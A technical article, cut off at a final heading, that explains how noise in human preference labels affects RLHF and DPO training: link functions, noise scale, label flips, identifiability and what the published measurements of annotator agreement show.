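# Robustness of preference-based alignment to unknown noise in human preference labels

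## How preference labels train a language model and where noise enters

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick one. They then adjust the model to produce more of what people picked. The technique became widely known with ChatGPT and remains a standard stage in training assistants.

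Preference labels are noisy because annotators hurry, misread, press the wrong button, and see pairs of responses so evenly matched that they might choose differently the next day. Standard training methods assume that this noise has a particular form and size. Nobody can observe the noise, so nobody can check the assumption directly. Researchers who study robustness to unknown noise try to determine how much harm a wrong assumption does and what to do about it.

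### From comparisons to a reward model

An annotator sees a prompt and two responses to it, and says which response is better. The record of that choice is a *preference label*. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes interfaces that collect more than this, such as a five-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or an eight-point scale with no middle, which rules out ties. Even so, developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. The chosen response need not be correct, either. Both may be wrong, and the label records only that one was better than the other. (Many teams now use AI judges in place of people, and Lambert notes that the mix behind the latest models is not public.)

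To train on such labels, a developer needs a number for how good each response is, called the *reward* and written $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Nobody observes the reward, so the developer infers it from the labels. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this at scale for Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network learned a reward function that fitted their choices, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained an agent to maximize that reward. The same method applied to text is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

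For text, the network that estimates the reward is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. Developers fit this *reward model* with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This probability depends only on the *reward gap*, the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it. Fitting means choosing the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

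The developer then trains the language model against the fitted reward. In this setting the language model goes by the name *policy*, written $\pi$, because it is a rule that gives each response a probability. The model before preference training is the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

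The second term penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards responses unlike any the annotators saw, where the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

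Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Up to a positive factor and a term that does not depend on the policy, the objective is minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution on the right. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution. It is the reference policy with probability shifted towards high-reward responses, more strongly when $\beta$ is small. If the rewards of two responses differ by 1, training multiplies the odds of the better one by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

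### Training without a reward model

The formula is of little direct use, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this by running the formula backwards. Write $\rho_\pi(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which a policy $\pi$ has raised or lowered the probability of a response. Solved for the reward, the formula then reads

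$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except the difference. Each policy therefore implies a reward gap for every pair, the *margin*:

$$m_\theta = \beta\,\big[\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big],$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the ratio for the policy with parameters $\theta$.

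Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts this margin where the reward gap used to be and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$

over the parameters $\theta$ of the language model. There is no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\beta$ survives, and does the same job as before. To reach a margin of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy has to shift the log-odds between the two responses by 10 relative to the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.5$ a shift of 2 is enough. Lambert credits DPO's simplicity for its wide use, in Llama 3 Instruct and the Tülu models among others.

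The gradient of this loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, weighting each pair by $\sigma(-m_\theta)$. The weight is one half at the start, when the policy and reference policy are identical. It falls towards zero as the policy comes to agree with the label and rises towards one if the policy contradicts it. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. With clean data, it is sensible to concentrate on the pairs the model gets wrong. But when the model has a pair right and the label is wrong, that label gets close to the largest possible weight.

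Noise enters DPO through individual bad labels and, less visibly, through the choice of $\sigma$, which is an assumption about how people err.

### Random utility and the link function

The usual justification for $\sigma$ comes from an old idea in psychology and economics, the *random utility* model. Each response has its reward, the annotator perceives that reward with a random shock added, and the response with the higher total wins:

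$$U_i = r_i + s\,\xi_i, \qquad i = 1, 2.$$

The shocks $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are independent draws from the same distribution, and $s$ is the *noise scale*, the size of the random part of the judgement relative to the reward. Write $\Delta = r_1 - r_2$ for the reward gap. Response 1 wins whenever $s(\xi_2 - \xi_1)$ is smaller than $\Delta$, and therefore

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = F\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right),$$

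where $F(t)$ is the probability that $\xi_2 - \xi_1$ falls below $t$. The function that turns a reward gap into a preference probability is the *link function*. As Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out, it is nothing other than the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the shocks, so to choose a link is to choose a noise distribution. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list what a link has to satisfy at a minimum. It must increase with the gap, and it must treat the two responses symmetrically, which forces a probability of one half when the rewards are equal. Plenty of functions pass, including a straight line cut off at 0 and 1.

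The logistic link comes from shocks with a Gumbel distribution, a right-skewed bell shape for which $P(\xi \le g) = \exp(-e^{-g})$. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) contains a short derivation. Set $s = 1$. If $\xi$ is Gumbel, then $e^{-\xi}$ has an exponential distribution with rate 1, the distribution of the waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average. It follows that $e^{-U_i} = e^{-r_i}e^{-\xi_i}$ is a waiting time with rate $e^{r_i}$, and the higher total corresponds to the shorter wait. When two such events race, the one with rate $a$ beats the one with rate $b$ with probability $a/(a+b)$. Hence

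$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model. With a general scale the gap becomes $\Delta/s$.

Gaussian shocks are simpler still. If each has standard deviation $s$, their difference is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the *probit* link, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, a quarter of a century before Bradley and Terry. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) mentions several further links in the literature, among them Cauchy and Weibull versions.

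There is little reason to think that annotators' shocks are Gumbel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the preference for the logistic form to mathematical convenience and a better fit in work on rating players of games like chess. The choice between logistic and probit links hardly matters over ordinary gaps. If the two links have the same variance, a gap that gives a 0.73 probability of picking the better response under the logistic link gives 0.71 under the probit. But at a gap of 8, the annotator picks the worse response about 3 times in 10,000 under the logistic link and about 5 times in a million under the probit. A label that contradicts a wide gap is therefore far less likely under Gaussian noise, and a loss with a probit link penalizes it more heavily.

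The scale affects the trained model more directly. The DPO loss omits $s$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. If the Bradley-Terry model holds but the true scale is 2, then with unlimited data and model capacity, DPO learns margins half as large as the true reward gaps. The resulting policy is the one that would be optimal for a coefficient of $2\beta$. Noisier annotators therefore leave the model closer to the reference policy than the developer intended.

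### Shocks and flips

Shocks cause misleading labels mostly when the reward gap is small, because the preference between two nearly equal responses depends largely on chance. They almost never change the preference when the gap is several times the noise scale. Other errors don't depend on the gap, such as when an annotator with a clear preference clicks on the wrong side or a script swaps two columns. These errors are *flips*, and the *flip rate* $\varepsilon$ is the share of labels recorded the wrong way round.

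Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, combine the two by first drawing a label from the Bradley-Terry model and then reversing some of the labels. With a common flip rate, the probability that the recorded label favours $y_1$ is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \varepsilon\left[1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)\right] \;=\; \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right).$$

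In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero even when the gap in reward between the two options is extreme. Half of random answers are correct by chance, so this amounts to a 5% flip rate. The DPO loss has no term for this kind of error.

When the reward gap is 1 and the noise scale is 1, the annotator prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Doubling the scale lowers this probability to $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and halving the scale raises it to $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. If the scale is 1 but 20% of the labels are flipped, the label favors the better response with probability $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.73 = 0.64$. The table also includes a much smaller and a much larger gap.

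| Noise | Gap 0.1 | Gap 1 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 0.5, no flips | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Scale 1, no flips | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Scale 2, no flips | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Scale 1, 20% flips | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

At a gap of 1, the flips have the same effect as a larger noise scale, since a scale of 1.76 without flips also gives a probability of 0.64. At a gap of 5, that scale would give 0.95, but the flips hold the probability at 0.80. A larger scale shrinks all margins in proportion, whereas flips shrink large margins the most. With 20% flips, the probability never rises above 0.80 however wide the gap, so the margin that minimizes DPO's expected loss on such labels never exceeds $\log 4$, or about 1.4.

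Often, no test can reliably tell whether a single label was flipped. Luo and colleagues calculate the error rate of an ideal test that knows the true reward gap $\Delta$, sees one label, and starts from even odds that the label was flipped. The test errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$, which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 0.7% at a gap of 5.

### When a label counts as a mistake

In the Bradley-Terry model, at a reward gap of 1 and a scale of 1, about 27 labels in 100 favour the response with the lower reward. These labels are correct under the model, because each accurately records what an annotator preferred at that moment. They are also needed to estimate the gap, since a 73 to 27 split implies a gap of 1 rather than 3. If the 27 were removed, every remaining label would favour the higher-reward response, and the loss for that pair would keep falling as the estimated gap grew, without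 reaching a minimum at any finite value.

Many papers still count these labels as errors. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) define a noisy label as any label that disagrees with the order of the true rewards. One of their three simulated annotators is the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable noise scale, which they set to 0.9 to get 20% "noise" on a summarization task and to 2.5 to get 35%. They also state that DPO provably learns a near-optimal policy from a large dataset free of noise in this sense. That is hard to reconcile with the derivation above, which assumes that labels are drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. If labels always followed the reward order, training would increase the margins without limit for any $\beta$.

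*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated annotators for robotics tasks, models Bradley-Terry randomness and accidental flips separately but describes both as producing wrong labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test of robustness to "preference noise" in which all 300,000 labels are ordinary Bradley-Terry draws and 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless order.

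Gao and colleagues put the share of noisy labels in practice at 20 to 40%, but those labels are not necessarily mistakes. Two annotators who share exactly the same rewards and never flip a label would still agree only 61% of the time on pairs with a reward gap of 1. The agreement rates of about 73% that Kaufmann and colleagues quote from two well-known RLHF projects could therefore arise without any flipped labels.

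A small human study by Rafailov and colleagues gives some support to the shock account. People agreed with each other 65% of the time when comparing summaries from two strong systems, and 87% of the time when one system was clearly worse. Shocks would explain that rise better than a fixed flip rate alone, which doesn't predict it. If annotators flip labels independently, 87% agreement also means that this group's flip rate was at most about 7%. They were volunteers, though, and may have taken more care than paid annotators do.

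The discussion so far has assumed that the link function and the noise scale are known, but in practice a developer has only the labels. Kallus notes that the usual approach is to assume a known link, such as the logistic or the probit. A developer also cannot infer the scale from binary labels because, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains, the labels depend on the reward gap only through its ratio to the scale. Views on noisy preference labels differ on what a developer should do when both the link and the scale are unknown.

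## Why the noise and its scale are unknown

If annotators prefer one response to another 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the reward gap is twice the noise scale. The gap could be 2 and the scale 1, or the gap could be 10 and the scale 5. More labels would make the 88% more precise, but they would never favour one explanation over the other, because for every positive number $c$

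$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c\,\Delta}{c\,s}\right).$$

Binary labels identify only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise scale. This is true for every link function in a random utility model, including the logistic, because each takes that ratio as its input. Doubling the scale therefore has the same effect as halving every gap, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this equivalence to make simulated annotators noisier.

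When the scale is the same for every label, a developer can fix the reward's units by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which treats the reward as a weighted sum of several component rewards, requires the weights to add up to 1, so the labels determine a single scale. DPO sets the scale to 1, and a developer can compensate for a wrong scale through $\beta$. If the true scale is 2, training with $\beta = 0.05$ gives the policy that the true rewards would give with $\beta = 0.1$. Developers who try several values of $\beta$ and keep the best policy therefore correct for the scale without learning its value.

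### When the scale varies

There is no reason for the scale to be the same everywhere. Annotators can be confident about which of two answers names the right capital city and much less sure which of two poems is better. The *heteroskedastic* (unequal-variance) Bradley-Terry model in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* gives each prompt its own noise scale $q(x)$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

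Multiplying the rewards and the scale for one prompt by the same number leaves every probability unchanged, and the number can differ from prompt to prompt. Annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so their labels don't establish a common unit of reward across prompts. Each prompt therefore has its own unknown scale.

In a Gaussian reward model, each response has its own standard deviation $s(x,y)$ as well as its own mean reward. Writing $r_i$ and $s_i$ for the mean and standard deviation of response $i$, the preference probability is

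$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that preference labels cannot identify these means and standard deviations. Adding a constant to both means leaves their difference, the numerator, unchanged. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by $c$ multiplies the numerator and denominator by $c$, so the ratio stays the same. To solve this, they collect a different kind of label, which rates single responses against two fixed thresholds.

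A varying noise scale matters for training. For example, the better response might lead by 1 on prompt A, where the scale is 0.5, and by 2 on prompt B, where the scale is 2.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward gap | 1 | 2 |
| Noise scale | 0.5 | 2 |
| Probability that the better response wins | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Gap inferred with a common scale of 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Log-odds shift the true rewards call for at $\beta = 0.1$ | 10 | 20 |
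| Log-odds shift DPO learns at $\beta = 0.1$ | 20 | 10 |

DPO pushes the policy twice as hard on prompt A, although the choice of response matters twice as much on prompt B. No single $\beta$ corrects both shifts. At $\beta = 0.2$ the shifts become 10 and 5, which is right for A but far too small for B. At $\beta = 0.05$ they become 40 and 20, which is right for B but four times too large for A.

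When annotators have different noise scales, pooling their labels also changes the shape of the link function, not only its scale. If half the annotators have a scale of 0.5 and half have a scale of 2, their pooled labels favour the better response 75% of the time at a gap of 1, as a common scale of 0.9 would predict. At a gap of 5 the figure is 96%, which implies a scale of 1.5, so no single scale fits both. *PEBS* (2026) points out that the standard objective pools annotators this way, without accounting for who gave which label.

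### When the fit gets the order wrong

In the example above, DPO still prefers the right response on each prompt, but it can fail to do so if the scale varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) constructs a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of Xing's numbers, annotators prefer the best response to the middle one 60% of the time, the best to the worst 60% of the time, and the middle to the worst 88% of the time. The majority is correct on every pair, but a Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of these comparisons gives the middle response a score of about 1.1 and the best response about 1.0, with the worst at 0. The middle response scores highest because it beats the worst one by such a large margin.

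Xing attributes the varying scale to limited attention. A near-even split can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw that few annotators noticed. The labels alone don't show which is the case. If the scale can differ for each pair, any set of rewards that orders each compared pair as the majority does can reproduce the label probabilities exactly. If annotators may also lean towards, say, the response shown first, any set of rewards can reproduce them.

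Even when the noise scale is known, detecting a weak preference takes many labels. Xing proves that the number of labels needed to decide which of two responses is better grows with the square of the ratio of the noise scale to the gap between the responses. When the gap is a tenth of the scale, ordering the two responses correctly with 95% reliability takes more than 320 labels on that pair.

Some forms of variation in the scale can be detected. Under a common scale, the log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model add up, so the log-odds of preferring the best answer to the middle one, plus those of preferring the middle one to the worst, should equal those of preferring the best to the worst. In Xing's example, the sum is 2.4 but the direct comparison gives 0.4. Xing looked for such discrepancies in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers.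 The discrepancies made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, significantly more than the average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling error alone (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, though, at about 0.0013 bits per comparison. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes across users and prompts can produce the same pattern, so lapses of attention may not be the cause. Running the test on each prompt separately would also miss a scale that varies only between prompts, because the log-odds within each prompt would still add up.

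### Where the "20 to 40%" figure comes from

Gao and colleagues estimate that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy, based on a table of ten published noise rates. Only one of the ten is for human annotators, whose noise rate was 19 to 37% on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for comparing chatbots. Five are for AI judges and four are for reward models.

The human figure goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Two people who judged the same pair of answers agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, and 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third option. Subtracting these numbers from 100 gives 19 and 37. (Gao and colleagues call the judges crowd workers, but most of the 58 were graduate students, whom the original paper treats as experts.)

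These rates measure how often two people disagree, not how often either one is wrong. Two people who each err independently about 11% of the time will disagree 19% of the time. Shocks alone would also produce 19% disagreement if every gap were 2.1 times the noise scale. The 37% is even harder to interpret as a noise rate for training, because it includes cases where one person picked a winner and the other called a tie, and binary labels don't allow ties.

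The remaining nine rates measure how often AI judges and reward models disagree with human labels. For example, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on MT-Bench 85% of the time excluding ties and 66% including them, which gives the 15 to 34% in the table. This disagreement combines the machine's errors with the randomness of the human labels. Even a reward model that had learned the true rewards perfectly would disagree with many of the labels on close pairs. So 20 to 40% is a fair summary of how often judges of various kinds disagree, but a developer can't infer from it what flip rate or noise scale to assume.

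### Newer measurements

Recent studies find similar levels of disagreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life, as one would expect if the ratio of gap to scale varied by topic. *SocialArena* (2026) offered annotators four labels instead of two. All three annotators chose the same label for 39% of samples, which implies 57% agreement between any two of them, compared with 25% by chance.

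Agreement is much higher in other datasets, though on a different measure. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for its 40,476 samples, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This version of kappa penalizes large disagreements on a graded scale far more than small ones. If two annotators each find a different response slightly better, kappa barely drops, even though their binary labels would be opposite. Kappa also depends on quality control. For the helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024), it was 0.47 at first and 0.71 after the vendor reviewed the annotations.

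None of these figures separates random noise from stable differences of opinion. Asking the same person twice separates them better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first found one response much better and 59% where they had found it slightly better. Shocks would produce this pattern. If all pairs were alike, 68% would mean that each person picks the response they really prefer 80% of the time, but ten people are too few for a reliable estimate.

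*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines scores out of 100 instead of comparisons. In PRISM, a dataset with ratings from people in 75 countries, annotators gave scores at least 15 points apart on 20% of the near-identical items they had rated more than once. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%, although those prompts were less alike and some of the differences in score may be justified.

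In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average. The paper concludes that the noise is not symmetric, which would be a problem for any model that treats it as random variation around a true reward. Part of the effect may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choices have been changed. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices, but on a fifth of the trials the explanation page presented the rejected response as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. This suggests that asking annotators to review their own choices would catch few flipped labels, though it doesn't show how often labels get flipped in practice, since Wu made the swaps deliberately.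 The same participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, only 56% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between researchers and annotators when the dataset was built.

### What the datasets lack

A typical preference dataset has only one label per pair of responses. Estimating how often people prefer one response to the other requires several labels for the same pair. Separating one person's randomness from differences between people requires repeated judgements with annotator identities recorded. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that the most widely used datasets lack such repeats.

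When each pair has only one label, even the basic form of the noise is hard to determine. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests its training method separately on flips and on shocks. Either kind of noise can make 27% of labels contradict the reward order, and a developer who knows neither the rewards nor which labels are wrong can't tell whether the errors fall mainly on pairs with similar rewards.

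A few extra labels may not be enough either. The paper on research reports treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical ceiling on the accuracy of any model trained on those labels, but whether it is one depends on the noise. If all pairs are equally difficult and each expert picks the better report 83% of the time, two experts agree on about 71% of pairs, but a perfect model would match 83% of labels. If instead 43% of pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin tosses, two experts still agree on about 71% of pairs, but a perfect model can match only about 71% of labels. In both cases all three experts agree on about 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% the paper reports, so three labels per pair cannot distinguish the two cases. At least four would be needed.

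If comparisons share a common scale, the shape of the link function is testable in principle, but the test needs a lot of data. Suppose people prefer response 1 to response 2 and response 2 to response 3, each 73% of the time. The logistic link then predicts that they prefer response 1 to response 3 in 88% of comparisons, and the probit link predicts 89%. Telling these apart takes thousands of labels on the same three responses. Most prompts in the training data for *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* have only one pair of responses. The paper also proves that, in its model, a single pair is not enough to identify a prompt's scale, even when annotators state how strong their preference is.

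### Estimating the scale with outside information

Researchers who study reward learning for robots usually express the noise scale as its inverse, the *rationality coefficient* $b = 1/s$, so that the preference probability is $\sigma(b\Delta)$. At $b = 0$ people choose at random, and when $b$ is large they almost always choose the better option. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the coefficient cannot be identified without a *calibration reward*, a reward function that the researchers already know.

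*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses such rewards. When people are told to judge by a known reward, the reward gaps are also known, so their choices determine the coefficient $b$. In simulated grid worlds, the researchers fitted $b$ on four calibration rewards, with five pieces of feedback each, and then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more. The inferred reward was about as good as one inferred with the true $b$. When the simulated people were very noisy, it was much better than one inferred with the usual default of 1.

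Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating rationality does more harm than underestimating it. If people never make mistakes, the true reward fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever rationality coefficient $b$ the learner assumes. But if someone picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 2, that choice has a probability of 0.12 under the true reward with $b = 1$, and about 1 in 22,000 with $b = 5$. At the higher value, a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward. They therefore advise erring on the low side.

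This advice may not carry over to DPO. Their learner chose among 1,000 candidate reward functions based on a handful of choices, whereas a language model can rescale its margins freely. With plenty of data and a common scale, overestimating rationality only keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which is cautious. Overconfidence is a more realistic concern when each pair has one label and a large model can fit individual mistakes. The true coefficient also isn't always the best one to assume. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) reports simulations of a related coefficient, which describes how well people choose the kind of feedback to give. In those simulations, assuming the correct value did not always minimize the expected loss of reward.

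Later work lets the coefficient vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lists methods that adjust it using information other than the labels: the annotator's expertise, the type of feedback, or the difficulty of the task as judged from clicks and time spent.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate the reward and the coefficient together, using background information about each annotator, such as age. They model both as linear functions of known features:

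$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y), \qquad b(z) = \psi_0(z) + \gamma^\top \psi(z),$$

where $z$ describes the annotator and the unknowns are $\theta$ and $\gamma$. Their algorithm alternates between the two, taking a step to improve $\theta$ with $\gamma$ fixed and then a step to improve $\gamma$ with $\theta$ fixed.

The term $\psi_0$ makes this possible. It has to be known in advance and cannot be zero everywhere. Without it, doubling $\gamma$ and halving $\theta$ would leave every probability unchanged, which is the original problem. For example, the 1 in $b(z) = 1 + \gamma \times \text{age}$ fixes the units by assumption. The convergence proof also requires the algorithm to start close to the true values and the two sets of parameters to interact only weakly. Because the coefficient depends on the annotator and not on the prompt, the method would still infer gaps of 2 and 1 for prompts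 A and B, where the true gaps are 1 and 2.

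## The view that the standard loss is enough

If developers can't infer the shape or size of the noise from the labels, they might reasonably train with the logistic loss anyway. The case for this is that a good policy depends on much less than the exact noise distribution. Several of the best arguments come from papers that propose a different loss.

### Only the order has to be right

A reward model can get every number wrong and still rank responses correctly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* names this property *order consistency*: of any two responses, the one with the higher true reward also gets the higher learned reward. The paper argues that developers need nothing more. It doesn't require annotators to follow the Bradley-Terry model, only to be right more often when the reward gap $\Delta$ is wider:

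$$P(\text{label matches the reward order} \mid \Delta) = \xi(|\Delta|),$$

where $\xi$ is any increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. The logistic and probit links both qualify, as does a logistic link with a flip rate below 50%.

Ranking responses in the right order is enough for *best-of-N sampling*, where the model writes $N$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Two reward models that rank responses in the same order always pick the same response.

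The logistic loss also finds the right order under fairly weak conditions. Suppose that both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same model, that all annotators share one link $F$ and one noise scale $s$, and that labels are unlimited. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted chance of beating a random opponent equals its actual chance:

$$\sum_k p_k\,\sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_k) = \sum_k p_k\,F\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_k}{s}\right).$$

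Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $p_k$ is the probability of drawing response $k$. The left-hand side increases with $\hat r_i$, and the right-hand side increases with the true reward $r_i$. A response with a higher true reward therefore gets a higher learned reward, even if $F$ is very different from a logistic curve.

The formal guarantee in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* is much narrower, applying only to a model that agrees with more than 85% of the recorded labels. A model can rarely do this when the labels are noisy. In one of the paper's examples, rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation 3.2 times the noise scale. Annotators follow the reward order on 84% of pairs in that example, so even a model with a perfect ranking would miss the threshold.

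### A correct order improves the policy

Unlike best-of-N sampling, DPO and RLHF depend on the size of the reward gaps as well as their signs. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a correct order still guarantees some improvement. If a learned reward $\hat r$ preserves the true order, the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximizes $\hat r$ minus the usual KL penalty has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy, for every penalty weight $\beta > 0$. The theorem assumes that the true rewards are not all equal and that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.

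The proof is short. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\rho(y) = \exp(\hat r(y)/\beta)/Z$. These multipliers average 1 under the reference policy, because the new probabilities must also sum to 1. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\rho\, r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\rho]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\rho, r).$$

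The multiplier $\rho$ increases with $\hat r$, so a response with a higher true reward also has a larger multiplier. The improvement is the covariance between the true reward and the multiplier, which is positive because the two always increase together. The same argument works for DPO if the trained policy's own multipliers increase with the true reward.

Nishimori and colleagues use the theorem to support a loss that tolerates wrong labels, but nothing in the proof depends on that loss.

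### A common scale cancels

Trying several values of $\beta$ corrects for a common noise scale, as the previous section explained. A developer can make the correction automatic by choosing a *KL budget* $\kappa$ instead, a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \kappa.$$

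The solution is again proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, with $\beta$ set so that the policy's KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals the budget. If every reward doubles, doubling $\beta$ gives the same policy. As Kallus points out, fixing the budget therefore makes the policy independent of the reward's units, and so of a common noise scale.

Kallus's procedure meets the budget without extra labels. It measures the KL divergence on a set of prompts and adjusts $\beta$ until the average equals $\kappa$. The error this adds to the policy shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts. Changing $\beta$ doesn't require retraining either, because mixing the next-token scores of the trained and reference models approximates the policy for the new value.

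### A test with 300,000 noisy labels

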